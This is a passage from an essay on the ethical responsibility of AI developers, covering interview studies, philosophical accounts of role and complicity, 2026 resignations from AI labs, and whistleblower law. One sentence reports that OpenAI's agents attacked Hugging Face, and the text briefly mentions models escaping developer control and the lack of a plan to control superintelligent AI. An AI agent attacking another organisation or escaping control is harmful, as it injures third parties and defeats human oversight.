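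People who agree to an interview about ethics probably think about it more than their coworkers do. Griffin and her colleagues infer that a broader sample would have given an even gloomier picture. They are probably right about awareness of ethical problems, but people who have had a bad experience at work may also be keener to talk, so these figures could overstate how common dilemmas are.

### What the supplier of one part can see

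Programmers build large systems out of modules, separate parts that exchange information in an agreed form. A good module hides its inner workings so that its author can improve it without disturbing anyone else. This is one of the oldest principles of software design and usually a sensible one, but it can also hide a change to an ethical limit.

Suppose one team writes the program that a filter uses to score requests, a second team sets the cut-off, and a third decides which products use the filter. When the second team raises the cut-off, the first team's code stays the same and still passes all its tests. The programmer who wrote it may still believe that the filter blocks the same requests as before. She may also never learn that the third team has put the filter into an app for schoolchildren, whose messages look nothing like the ones she tested.

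In *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (2023), David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus studied how the division of work in AI development affects people's sense of responsibility. They interviewed 27 AI engineers from industry, universities and open-source projects. Guidelines on responsible AI often recommend that engineers consider how their systems might cause harm. Many of those interviewed thought this was outside their power, ability or responsibility, and some thought it was work for the next or previous person in the supply chain.

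Each of these answers needs a different reply. An engineer who cannot change a product, or cannot know where her code goes, has at least a partial excuse, because blame requires control and knowledge. "It isn't my responsibility" is a weaker excuse, since it only describes how the company has divided the work, and the company may have divided it badly or given this task to no one.

Widder and Nafus borrow a remedy from the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, who argued that designers should stop imagining that they see a technology from no particular position. Under what she called *located accountability*, a person answers for her own position and her relations with the people around it. The scorer's author therefore doesn't have to foresee every use of her program. She can tell the second team which cut-offs she has tested and with what sort of messages, and ask them to tell her before they choose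 another. This is a much smaller task than predicting AI's effects on society, and it is harder to refuse.

This depends on being able to contact the next person. Someone who publishes a free component may have thousands of users she will never meet, and the best she can do is attach clear warnings. People who build on another company's model have the reverse problem, because they cannot see what its maker has changed.

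### Product managers who trusted someone else

In many software companies, a product manager decides what a team builds and in what order. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (Smith, Luka and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 25 product managers in the United States and a survey of 303 people in several countries who work in product management. All used generative AI at work or were building it into products.

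Earlier studies found that engineers and company ethicists see the product manager as the person who decides whether to act on an ethical concern. The product managers did not see themselves that way. Some, mostly at larger companies, assumed that another team was already dealing with ethics. One described the many teams a product passes through and said, "I'm just trusting my colleagues have already approved this". If the engineers on his team are trusting him in turn, the product can reach the public without anyone having checked it for ethical problems. The people on Meta's list of approvers may have relied on each other in this way, as the skimming reviewers did in the invented example.

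Smith and colleagues conclude that product managers act as guardrails who uphold standards set by senior leaders, not as gatekeepers with their own moral authority. This changes the picture engineers gave earlier. But the evidence is the managers' own accounts of themselves, and this view of the job gives them the least responsibility. A manager who controls a team's priorities has some independent power, even if she prefers not to think of it as moral.

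She also has reasons to avoid using it. One interviewee explained that "promotions and rewards are very tied to shipping stuff". Another complained that he could not find out what had gone into the models he built on, saying "I don't know what values were applied" when their makers added safety limits. If he doesn't know the original limits, he is unlikely to notice when they change.

In the survey, 77 per cent said that they or their team lacked clarity about what responsibility looks like. That figure may be unreliable, because 27 per cent ticked "none" in the same list of challenges. The two groups add up to 315 people, but the survey had only 303 respondents, so at least 12 must have ticked both, unless the table contains a mistake. About 80 per cent had taken at least one step towards using AI responsibly. The most common step was protecting private data (47 per cent), which one person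 can do alone. Only 14 per cent had done adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave.

People whose companies had a policy on generative AI were much more likely to have done such testing. Smith and colleagues describe some practices as up to fourteen times more likely under the right conditions, but that figure comes from an odds ratio of 14.4. If 5 per cent of people without a policy did the testing (an invented figure), that ratio would mean about 43 per cent of people with a policy did, which is less than nine times the share. The policy may not have caused the difference, since a company that takes testing seriously is also more likely to write a policy. Commitment from leaders was associated with every practice in the survey, with odds 1.9 to 4.4 times as high.

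One interviewee said his company records every piece of data a product uses, including how staff collected it and on what terms, and gives each approved request a number that stays with the product. A security or compliance reviewer can look up the number later. A similar record for ethical limits would let the scorer's author discover that the cut-off had changed, and would give the trusting product manager something to check.

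### Two kinds of answer in health care

Mildred Cho, a medical ethicist at Stanford, and her colleagues interviewed 40 people in the United States who build machine-learning programs that make predictions for health care. Some made statements that showed moral disengagement, distancing themselves from possible harm. Others recognised that they could create hazards, felt the moral weight of their design decisions and thought it was up to them to reduce the danger. Interviewees also expressed uncertainty about an individual's responsibilities when working for a company.

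Developers in the same field, whose work affects patients, therefore gave quite different answers. That counts against the idea that building AI inevitably weakens a person's sense of responsibility. It does not show who behaves better, because how developers talk about their duties may not match how carefully they test their models.

The difference has practical consequences in medicine. *Developer Perspectives on Potential Harms of Machine Learning Predictive Analytics* (Nichol, Sankar, Cho and colleagues, 2023) notes a shift towards regulation that relies heavily on companies to police themselves. Such a system places a lot of trust in developers who feel responsible and offers little when those in charge do not.

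It may be possible to move people from one group towards the other. In *Machine learning for precision medicine*, researchers asked developers to work on an imaginary medical system while picturing themselves as someone it affected. The exercise seemed to make them more aware of how their choices could affect others. Whether that awareness carried over into their ordinary work probably depends on whether anyone there had time for it.

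### Who is missing from the interviews

These studies rely on small groups of volunteers describing themselves. People asked about ethics tend to give respectable answers, and none of the researchers could check those answers against code, emails or test results, which investigators used in the Volkswagen and Uber cases. The survey of product management is larger, but its criteria for taking part were looser. Fewer than half of its respondents called themselves product managers, almost a quarter worked in product marketing, and someone who only used a chatbot at work could qualify.

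There is also little evidence about developers at the leading AI laboratories, where it would be most useful here. None of the researchers set out to sample these laboratories, and anonymity makes it hard to tell how many participants worked at one. A person who writes OpenAI's Model Spec or helps set Anthropic's safety thresholds may see her role very differently from a data scientist at an insurance company. She probably hears far more about the dangers of AI, and she may own shares whose value depends on the next launch. Griffin finished her interviews a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when far fewer developers had reason to expect public debate about their work.

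Research on how AI developers approach ethics is slowly growing. Fantus, Li and colleagues (2026) used focus groups for *Ethical Knowledge, Challenges, and Institutional Strategies Among Medical AI Developers and Researchers* because, they note, researchers know far less about how developers of medical AI handle ethical problems than about the views of doctors and patients. For now, the interviews are good evidence that certain ways of thinking exist among developers, but poor evidence of how common they are.

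### The man who scheduled the trains

Developers who believe that what happens to their work is not their concern may be wrong. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre (1999) examines a much darker version of that belief in *Social Structures and their Threats to Moral Agency*. He imagines a railway official called J, who schedules trains. Early in his career J was mildly curious about what they carried, but his superiors told him firmly to attend to his own job, and he got used to not asking. Later the trains carried munitions, and Jews on their way to extermination camps. When people questioned him afterwards, J said sincerely that he had not known, and added, "It was not for someone in my position to know".

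MacIntyre accepts that a role sometimes requires a person to ignore things. An examiner should give the prize to the candidate with the highest marks, even if the prize will make an arrogant young man unbearable. But a clerk in a lost-property office should not hand a gun back to an owner he knows to be dangerously paranoid, although returning property is his job. MacIntyre offers no formula for telling such cases apart, but he thinks that being able to do so, and to give reasons, is part of what makes someone a moral agent.

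It helps to ask whom the ignorance protects. The examiner ignores the candidates' characters to be fair to all of them. An engineer who builds an encrypted messaging service and cannot read the messages is protecting her users. When the scorer's author doesn't know where her program goes, her ignorance is mainly convenient for her and her employer, and it doesn't help the people the filter is supposed to keep safe.

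J had learned from everyone around him that a good person does his assigned duties and leaves other matters alone. MacIntyre therefore asks whether a society can stop people from seeing themselves as moral agents at all. In his account, a moral agent has to think of herself as more than her roles. She also needs confidence in her own judgement, which she earns by submitting it to the criticism of reliable friends and colleagues. And she has to regard herself as accountable to other people for her reasons, not only for doing her job. All this requires a setting where people can question the usual standards in everyday life.

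### What counts as an excuse

Griffin, Green and Welie apply this account to AI in *Excuses, excuses* (2025). They argue that developers are central to the business and science of AI, yet the industry and the public hardly treat them as moral agents, and that this is unjustifiable. Like Cooper and colleagues, they start from the excuses that Thompson and Nissenbaum connected with the problem of many hands. Devdiscourse's summary, *‘Problem of many hands’ shields AI developers from blame* (2025), lists four excuses and the replies to them.

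| Excuse | What the developer says | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | I answer only for the use I intended | If you can foresee a misuse, you should design against it |
| Ignorance | Nobody can predict how people will use the system | You chose and refined the data, so you are well placed to anticipate misuse |
| Compulsion | The company told me to | The pressure is real, but you often choose settings and thresholds yourself |
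| Inevitability | Some bias or job loss is the price of progress | Then you have more reason to reduce it |

The replies to intention and inevitability are convincing. A locksmith who sells a master key to a stranger cannot excuse himself by saying he meant it for honest use. The reply to ignorance goes too far when the work is divided among separate teams. Someone who assembled the training data may foresee which faces a system will fail to recognise but may have no idea that a customer plans to use it at a border crossing, which the customer's own engineers are much better placed to anticipate. Her ignorance is still a poor excuse if she could have asked and chose not to.

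The reply to developers who say they were compelled works only if they had some discretion. In Griffin's interviews, 17 people could pause a project, while seven could not and, it seems, could not formally escalate the matter either. It would be unfair to answer both groups the same way.

According to Devdiscourse, Griffin, Green and Welie reviewed a dozen studies of developers and found that some have strong convictions and act on them, while others have grown tired of raising concerns that managers ignore. In *Excuses, excuses*, the three conclude that developers do see themselves as responsible for more than their role, but lack a robust community that will examine their moral choices, and often a workplace where they could act on the result. In *AI's moral architects*, a Maastricht University interview about her research, Griffin says that developers who present a model at a conference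 face purely technical scrutiny.

This diagnosis is plausible, but colleagues are not always the reliable critics MacIntyre had in mind. They work to the same deadline and may also own shares in the company. A friend outside it would be more independent, although a confidentiality agreement may keep the developer from telling her enough to get a useful opinion.

If moral agency needs a supportive setting, and developers do not have one, perhaps they are less responsible than *Excuses, excuses* suggests. But MacIntyre thinks that people who keep their working lives separate from their other moral commitments help to maintain that separation, so they share responsibility for it with the society that encourages it. This is harsh on a junior programmer in her first job, but fairer to someone who has spent fifteen years in the industry and helped to decide what newcomers may ask about.

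Some developers resist unethical requests secretly. Griffin told Maastricht University that they may deliberately do a bad job, or claim that a request is technically impossible. A developer who secretly builds something worse than her employer asked for is also making a quiet change, though it is easy to sympathise with her, especially if she would lose her job for refusing openly. The next engineer may rely on the faulty part without knowing it is faulty, and the manager who made the request never learns that anyone thought it was wrong.

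### Whether employees should carry this burden

Many people would object that developers' consciences are the wrong thing to focus on. An engineer usually does not choose the business model or the launch date, and her employer can replace her. An ethics course costs a company much less than delaying a product. If something goes wrong, the company can point to the course and blame the engineer who took it, much as Volkswagen's American head blamed "a couple of software engineers".

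In Griffin's interviews, four developers could not do what they thought was right, and three of them left their team or company. If the people who care most about an ethical limit keep leaving, a company that relies on individual conscience to uphold it will gradually have fewer people who do.

Brian Boyd makes a moderate version of the objection in *Making Coders Moral Is Not a Good Enough Answer to AI Ethics* (The New Atlantis, 2026). Like Griffin, he relies on MacIntyre, but he uses a different part of MacIntyre's work, the claim that good practices survive only inside well-ordered institutions. Boyd calls virtuous computer scientists "necessary but insufficient". He says they also need companies that welcome moral judgement and seek profit only as a result of helping people to live well. That is a very demanding condition, and Boyd does not explain what a conscientious programmer should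 do if no such company has hired her.

The survey of product management gives the objection some support, since the practices most closely tied to clear incentives were those that need time, money and several people. Griffin thinks companies or their chief executives should bear legal responsibility, but she also wants developers to account for their choices, partly because of what she calls "the plausible deniability of only having contributed a small piece". Her example is the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal, which brought down the government in 2021 after the authorities had wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters. She says someone set the parameters that marked single mothers and people with foreign-sounding names as suspicious, but nobody thought to include the developers in the public discussion.

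The objection is right that executives should carry most of the burden, because they control the incentives and deadlines and decide whether anybody has time to look for harm. But giving developers more responsibility doesn't reduce that of executives, just as giving a fifth person a veto doesn't make the other four approvers less responsible. Executives also depend on what developers tell them. One of Griffin's participants saw a danger in this, because a technical expert who is the only person to understand a system can effectively sway the decision about it.

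A developer's responsibility should therefore depend on what she can find out and what she can stop. An engineer with the authority to pause a project cannot rely much on the objection. The developer who wrote the scorer can rely on it more, because her company arranged the work so that she would not hear about the cut-off. Her managers cannot fairly blame her for failing to oppose a change they never mentioned, but a parent whose child got a dangerous answer might reasonably want to know why she never asked.

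## Objecting, reporting and resigning: the AI departures of 2026

An engineer who learns that her company has loosened an ethical limit on its AI system can object to her managers, report the change to someone outside the company, or resign. In 2026 several researchers resigned from leading AI companies and publicly explained why, but only some of their reasons involved a changed limit.

| Researcher | Left | Main objection | Did it concern a changed limit? | Known cost |
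|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic | February | Pressure to set aside the company's values | He named none | His job |
| Zoë Hitzig, OpenAI | February | Advertising in ChatGPT | Partly, since she feared OpenAI's principles were eroding | Her job |
| Alex Turner, Google DeepMind | June | The Pentagon agreement | Yes, the weapons pledge | His job, with no other lined up |
| Shaya Zarkesh, Anthropic | About August | Anthropic's effect on the AI race | Yes, the promise to pause, among other things | His job |
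| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic | September | The race to build superintelligence | No | His job and all his Anthropic shares |

### What they objected to

Sharma led Anthropic's research on safeguards. In his resignation letter, *Why I Left Anthropic*, he wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", but he gave no example and did not say what he thought Anthropic should change. In a footnote, he mentioned two internal documents he had written, one about strengthening the company's safety mission through transparency and accountability, and said that confidentiality agreements prevented him from sharing them. He left 15 days before Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but nothing in the letter connects the two events. He then announced a period of silence and said he hoped to study poetry.

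Hitzig was more specific in a New York Times essay quoted by Scripps News, where she called users' conversations with ChatGPT an "archive of human candor". She argued that advertising would tempt OpenAI to influence those users in ways nobody yet understands, and that the erosion of its principles to maximise engagement "may already be underway". She was thus claiming, tentatively, that OpenAI's ethical limits were already changing. But OpenAI had said publicly that it was looking for new sources of revenue, so she was mainly warning about what advertising would lead to.

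Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, had spent three years working on the early stages of training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He had moved to Anthropic that year because of its reputation for safety, according to RMF24's *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji*. In early September he wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives". But he told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, though he expected it to, because companies under pressure to race "have to cut corners". He left Anthropic after four months, two months before his first shares in the company would have vested. He still owned shares in OpenAI.

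Coxon's post had more than 115 million views by the next day. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention to AI risk, which the heads of leading AI companies increased by calling for a slowdown. It is hard to say how much of this attention Coxon caused, because more than 1,300 employees of AI companies had already signed a letter in July asking for ways to slow automated AI development, and OpenAI's agents had recently attacked another company, Hugging Face.

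Turner, whose contract proposals did not prevent the Pentagon agreement, is the clearest example of someone who resigned over a changed limit. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, he says he learned from a Signal group at 11:45 pm that Google had signed. The Free Press Journal's *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'* quotes him as saying that he was unemployed and had declined an approach from OpenAI's safety team, which makes it harder to dismiss his resignation as a career move. Google said it had been receptive to his ideas, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer de la Google a demisionat din cauza acordului companiei*. In *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, Biddle (2026) contrasts Sofia Liguori's objection to existing military contracts with speculative fears of an AI apocalypse.

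Zarkesh led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, written about three months after he quit, Zarkesh (2026) lists the promise to pause among several safety policies that had given way to competition. He stayed for roughly six months after the promise was removed, so that was not what finally made him leave. He thinks Anthropic has a motive to distrust its rivals, because the more responsible they seem, the harder it is to justify racing them. He also says he did not appreciate "the extent of my own motivated reasoning until I left". The admission is useful because an employee who sincerely believes her company's reasons will not feel that she is keeping quiet about anything. Zarkesh also credits Anthropic for bringing in outside evaluators and delaying its next large training run.

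### The colleagues who stayed

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied to Coxon's post, saying that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade", as quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). (A CNN story, carried by KSL as *'Gambling with our lives'*, reversed this to under 10 per cent.) He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for keeping superintelligent AI under control. In a later post he pointed out that Anthropic's Risk Report describes the danger from present models as small.

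In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, Nolan (2026) reports that Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, also agreed. Speaking for himself, Marks wrote that the most senior employees were the most worried. He said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

Many readers wondered how anyone could believe this and keep working at Anthropic. Hubinger and Marks could say that their work makes the models safer and that whoever replaced them might care less. They also told the public what people inside the company believe, which is much of what a resignation is supposed to do. Because they still worked there, their word arguably carried more weight than Coxon's, and CNN reported that his post spread quickly after Hubinger endorsed it.

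### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Albert Hirschman called leaving *exit* and complaining *voice*, and connected loyalty with staying to complain. He noticed that exit and voice can interfere with each other, because the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, and hardly anyone is then left to complain. But a complaint has more force if the person making it could leave.

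A company also learns very little from a resignation unless the person gives a reason. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, seems to understand this, since he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, and adds that recruits may say whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear. When Turner resigned, he told Google exactly which terms would have kept him, whereas Sharma told Anthropic almost nothing it could act on, at least in public.

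Hirschman's most useful point for AI is that people can't escape what he called public evils by leaving the organization that produces them. Unlike a customer who leaves a bad restaurant, a researcher who leaves an AI company still has to live in the world it is helping to make. She may therefore stay, and stay too long, because she fears the company would get worse without her. Hirschman thought this had happened to American officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War. While the bombing continued, President Johnson is said to have greeted one of them at a meeting as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing", a joke that made the man's dissent part of the routine.

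Hubinger could end up in a similar position, since a company that wants to look responsible benefits from having a few openly worried researchers. That depends on what changes when he speaks, which outsiders can only partly see. Rob Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues that pressure from staff has worked surprisingly well for the effort people have put into it, partly because companies fear losing people they need. If he is right, employees who are hard to replace should speak up more than they probably do.

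A designer who notices that a filter's cut-off has gone from 0.5 to 0.7 should normally raise the change with her managers before she considers resigning. They may not know about it, or may know of a second safeguard that she doesn't. Leaving without a word is the worst choice for the people the filter protects, because it removes someone who remembers the old figure, and her replacement will think of 0.7 as normal.

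### A recommendation that lost

The dispute over Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, is about what OpenAI's staff did after one person's conversations alarmed them. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged a ChatGPT account belonging to Jesse Van Rootselaar for "gun violence activity and planning", according to one of the lawsuits. OpenAI closed the account but did not tell the police. The following February, according to the authorities, Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home and then five students and a teacher at a school, before killing herself. About two dozen other people were injured.

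Families of seven victims sued in April 2026, and 30 more people later filed complaints. NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* reports the plaintiffs' allegation that OpenAI's investigators read the conversations, found a credible threat to real people and recommended alerting the Canadian police. The plaintiffs also allege that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and is led by Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators, and that the chief executive, Sam Altman, ratified the decision. They make the claim about who decided "on information and belief", which means they do not claim to know it first-hand.

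Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told NPR it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had taken part in the original decision. He said that the investigators report to him, not to Lehane, and that politics and public relations play no part. In the quoted remarks, he did not say whether the investigators had recommended a report. Altman has apologised to the town for not alerting the police. No court has yet decided which account is right.

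Even if the plaintiffs are right that an investigator recommended calling the police and was overruled, it doesn't follow that she should have called them herself. To use invented figures, suppose she is overruled about 50 users in a year, and one of them will go on to attack someone. If she went to the police every time, she would give them the private conversations of 49 people who were never going to hurt anybody, and an armed visit to a disturbed teenager can also end badly. We remember the one case because we know how it ended. An investigator can usually accept a decision she disagrees with, as long as somebody competent has weighed the danger against the users' privacy.

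This is why the dispute about Lehane matters morally as well as legally. If the people who overruled her were thinking about the company's image, she was deferring to a judgement about safety that nobody had made. If Kwon is right, her deference was reasonable, even though the result was terrible. She could have tried to find out which by asking for the reasons in writing. She could also have asked what new evidence would change the answer and who would check whether the user came back. Van Rootselaar did come back, with a second account that OpenAI says it discovered only after the shooting.

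An investigator's job is mostly to advise, so once she has advised well and pressed her case, she has done most of what she owes. But when managers overrule an engineer about a filter, they usually expect her to build or maintain the looser one. If she does, she takes part in what she opposed, like any Volkswagen engineer who objected to the defeat device and then worked on it. The engineers who argued against launching Challenger were also overruled, but they had no further part in the launch.

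### De George's conditions

The philosopher Richard De George proposed the best-known test for when an employee may or must go outside her company. He developed it in a 1981 article about the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could rupture and catch fire when another vehicle hit it from behind. He thought critics were expecting Ford's engineers to be heroes. On his account, an employee may blow the whistle if the first three of these conditions hold, and must do so only if all five do:

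1. The company's product or policy will do serious and considerable harm to the public.
2. She has reported the threat to her immediate superior and made her moral concern clear.
3. Her superior has done nothing effective, and she has exhausted the other channels inside the company, up to the board if necessary.
4. She has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable and impartial observer.
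5. She has good reason to think that going public will bring about the necessary change, and the chance of success is worth the risk to her.

For the engineer with the filter, the first condition depends on what the extra requests are about. If they are about cheap padlocks, she should complain internally and go no further, but if they are about culturing pathogens, the harm is serious enough to meet the condition. Her evidence would be the log of the change and a sample of the requests that now get through, and she should be able to name the colleague who approved the change.

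Coxon's post does not fit De George's test well. His evidence was mostly what colleagues believed and what he expected the race to do to them, and he said he had not seen the company cut corners. The post was closer to a protest than to a report. The test would therefore not have required him to write it, though that is no reason to think he was wrong to.

The third condition can take too long to meet. De George was thinking of cars, which a company can recall, but a model can reach millions of users on the day of its release, and nobody can retrieve its weights once a company has published them. The fifth condition has the odd result that employees have less duty to speak at companies that ignore criticism, because those who expect to be ignored are not required to speak. An employee may reasonably weigh a small chance of success against a large personal risk, but she should not treat her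 pessimism as permission to say nothing to anyone.

### Davis on complicity

In *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996), Michael Davis objected that this kind of theory wrongly treats the whistleblower as a passer-by who could prevent a harm with little personal sacrifice. Real whistleblowers usually suffer heavily for reporting and seldom prevent the harm. They are also rarely passers-by, because most of them learned what they know by working on the thing they report.

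Davis therefore grounds the duty in complicity. On this account, you must reveal what you know to the public or a suitable authority if you learned it through your work for a legitimate organisation you joined voluntarily, and if you believe that the organisation is engaged in serious moral wrongdoing to which your work will contribute unless you speak. Those beliefs must be justified and true. The duty doesn't depend on whether speaking will succeed, because its purpose is to stop you contributing to the wrong.

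The two accounts disagree about who has a duty to speak up about the filter. The engineer who maintains it contributes to whatever it now lets through, so if the new cut-off is seriously wrong, Davis's theory requires her to speak even if she expects nobody to listen. A colleague from the payments team who saw the new figure on a shared screen contributes nothing, so Davis's theory gives her no duty. De George's theory might give her one if she had good evidence. Most people would agree with De George about the colleague, because someone who knows of a grave danger and could easily report it ought to, whether or not she helped to cause it.

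Under Davis's theory, an engineer cannot escape the duty just by resigning, because her work can still contribute to the harm after she leaves. Her code may still run the filter, for example, with someone else maintaining it. So if she knows before she leaves that a change to the limit is dangerous, she should at least tell someone with the power to act, rather than resign silently.

Davis is more convincing about who has the strongest duty, and De George about what that person should do first. A designer whose own work carries the change has the most reason to speak up. She should begin inside the company unless the danger is too urgent or the people she would tell are hiding the change.

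### What professional codes ask

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main society for computer scientists, revised its code of ethics in 2018. The code obliges members to report signs of risk that might result in harm. If leaders do nothing, it says, "it may be necessary to 'blow the whistle'", but it warns that careless reports can also cause harm. Members should keep information confidential unless it is evidence that someone has broken the law, the organisation's own regulations or the code, and they should disclose such evidence only to appropriate authorities. Including the organisation's own regulations helps designers, because a colleague who moves a cut-off without the required review may have broken a company rule but no law.

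Under the code of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), members agree to hold the public's safety, health and welfare paramount, to "disclose promptly factors that might endanger the public or the environment", and not to retaliate against anyone who reports a violation. The code doesn't specify to whom they should disclose these factors, or what to do when an employer forbids it.

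Neither code can protect anyone. Software engineers generally do not need a licence or have to join either body, and each body can do no more than expel a member. The codes are still useful in an argument with a manager because they let an engineer cite a standard that she did not make up for the occasion.

### What the law protects

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, is the first American law written for this situation. It forbids developers of the most powerful models from retaliating against certain employees who report a problem to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with power to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because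 of a *catastrophic risk*.

The act defines catastrophic risk narrowly. The model would have to contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, and only in certain ways, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The Tumbler Ridge shooting would fall below the casualty threshold. The act also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, which seems to rule out most of what worried Turner about the Pentagon.

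SB 53 protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It excludes contractors and may exclude a product manager who happens to find a changed threshold. It also doesn't protect posts on X. Its most practical provision may be a less noticed one that lets engineers reach the board even if they could never get a meeting with it. The largest developers must give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and show the reports to officers and directors every quarter.

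An older California law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects employees in any job who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of a law or regulation. It covers more employees than SB 53 but protects them only when they report a suspected violation.

The European Union's whistleblower directive protects more people, covering contractors, job applicants and former employees as well as current staff. Since 2 August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. People can report these breaches inside the company or directly to an authority, and the EU's AI Office runs an anonymous channel. The directive also protects some people who go public, for instance if the authorities have failed to act in time or the danger is imminent. These conditions are fairly close to De George's list. Acts that "defeat the object or the purpose" of the rules count as breaches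 even if they are not strictly unlawful. But the AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

The United States has no equivalent federal law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with bipartisan support. It would protect employees and contractors who report a violation of federal law, or a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger that AI poses to public safety, public health or national security. Reports of such a danger could be protected even if no law had been broken, and employers could not make staff sign these rights away. The bill was apparently still a proposal in late 2026, and CNN's report on Coxon described Congress as so far unwilling to rein in the technology.

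A federal law could also weaken California's. Wiblin describes a leaked draft bill from Anthropic that would bar states from requiring AI companies to publish their safety plans or report incidents. Even if such a law left SB 53's retaliation rules alone, employees would have fewer violations to report. Mowshowitz notes that Amodei, in his second essay on pacing AI development, opposed broad preemption, a federal law that would override most state rules.

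### Lawful changes

Most of these laws protect people who report lawbreaking or an extreme danger. AI companies set many of their ethical limits themselves, so they can usually loosen these limits without breaking any law.

| Change | Why it is probably lawful | What might make it reportable |
|---|---|---|
| Google removes its weapons pledge | No law required the pledge | A false public statement about what Google still forbids |
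| Anthropic drops its promise to pause | The company could revise its own policy | Breaking the safety framework that SB 53 requires it to publish |
| OpenAI changes "should not" to "should never" | No law sets the wording | Safety claims that the company knows are false |
| A manager raises a filter's cut-off to 0.7 | The company chose the old figure | Advertising that still promises the old protection |

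The right-hand column suggests that a designer should look for a mismatch between a developer's published safety framework and its practice. SB 53 requires the largest developers to follow their published frameworks, and to publish any material change with a justification within 30 days. A developer that openly weakens its framework has complied, however bad its reasons, but one that weakens its practice and leaves the old text on its website may have broken the law. An employee who reports that mismatch has a much stronger claim to protection. Consumer law can work in a similar way, since it generally forbids companies to deceive customers about what they sell. The law is right to treat a secret change more severely than an announced one, but an announced change can do just as much harm.

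Britain's whistleblowing rules, which date from 1998, go further. They protect a worker who reasonably believes that someone's health or safety is in danger and that reporting it is in the public interest, whether or not anybody has broken a law. A DeepMind engineer in London could rely on them if she reported to her employer that a looser filter was putting children at risk, while an engineer in California who reported the same change might have no protection.

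### What dissent costs

Whether an employee had a reasonable alternative to going along with a wrong depends partly on what she would have lost by objecting. AI researchers may lose a great deal or surprisingly little, depending on their contracts, shares and immigration status.

Confidentiality terms are the most common obstacle. Sharma says they stopped him from sharing his own memos, so the public cannot judge whether Anthropic ignored good advice. Companies can legitimately keep the details of a filter secret from the public, but not from regulators. American trade-secret law gives immunity to someone who reveals a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. A confidentiality agreement therefore gives an engineer a good excuse for not publishing a threshold and a weaker one for not reporting a suspected crime, but it does not excuse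 her from telling her manager.

Losing shares is a more awkward excuse. Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving two months early, and he pointed out that he no longer gained anything by talking up the company's value. Few people would say he was obliged to do this, and someone who waited the two months before speaking would have done nothing terrible, unless the danger was immediate. But losing a large sum isn't always a hardship. In an invented example, one engineer would forfeit $3 million in unvested shares and still have $2 million in the bank, while another has $40,000 in savings and would forfeit only her salary. The second has the better excuse, even though she would lose far less money, because what matters is what each would have left to live on. For much the same reason, Judge Cox was unmoved by Liang's wish to keep a five-bedroom house.

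It is worse when a company threatens shares that an employee has already earned. Until May 2024 OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a promise not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing vested shares. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign although he believed refusing would cost him about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. OpenAI dropped the policy after journalists exposed it, and said it would not take anyone's vested shares. Kokotajlo did more than anyone could have demanded of him. Former colleagues who signed have a fair excuse for their silence, and the executives who approved the terms share the blame for any dangers those colleagues kept quiet about.

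An engineer on a work visa may have the most to lose. Many technology companies in the United States hire foreign specialists on H-1B visas. If she has one and loses her job, she normally has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change her status or leave the country. Her children may have to leave their school, and a pending application for permanent residence may fail. It would be unfair to expect her to refuse an instruction as readily as a citizen with the same doubts, and fairer to expect the citizen on her team to raise the objection for both of them.

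These risks apply mainly to refusing, resigning and going public. Asking why a cut-off has changed usually carries little risk, and asking through an anonymous channel carries even less. The engineer on a visa may be excused for not resigning over the filter, but not for failing to ask about it, unless her company punishes people for asking questions. If it does, her managers are more to blame for her silence than she is.
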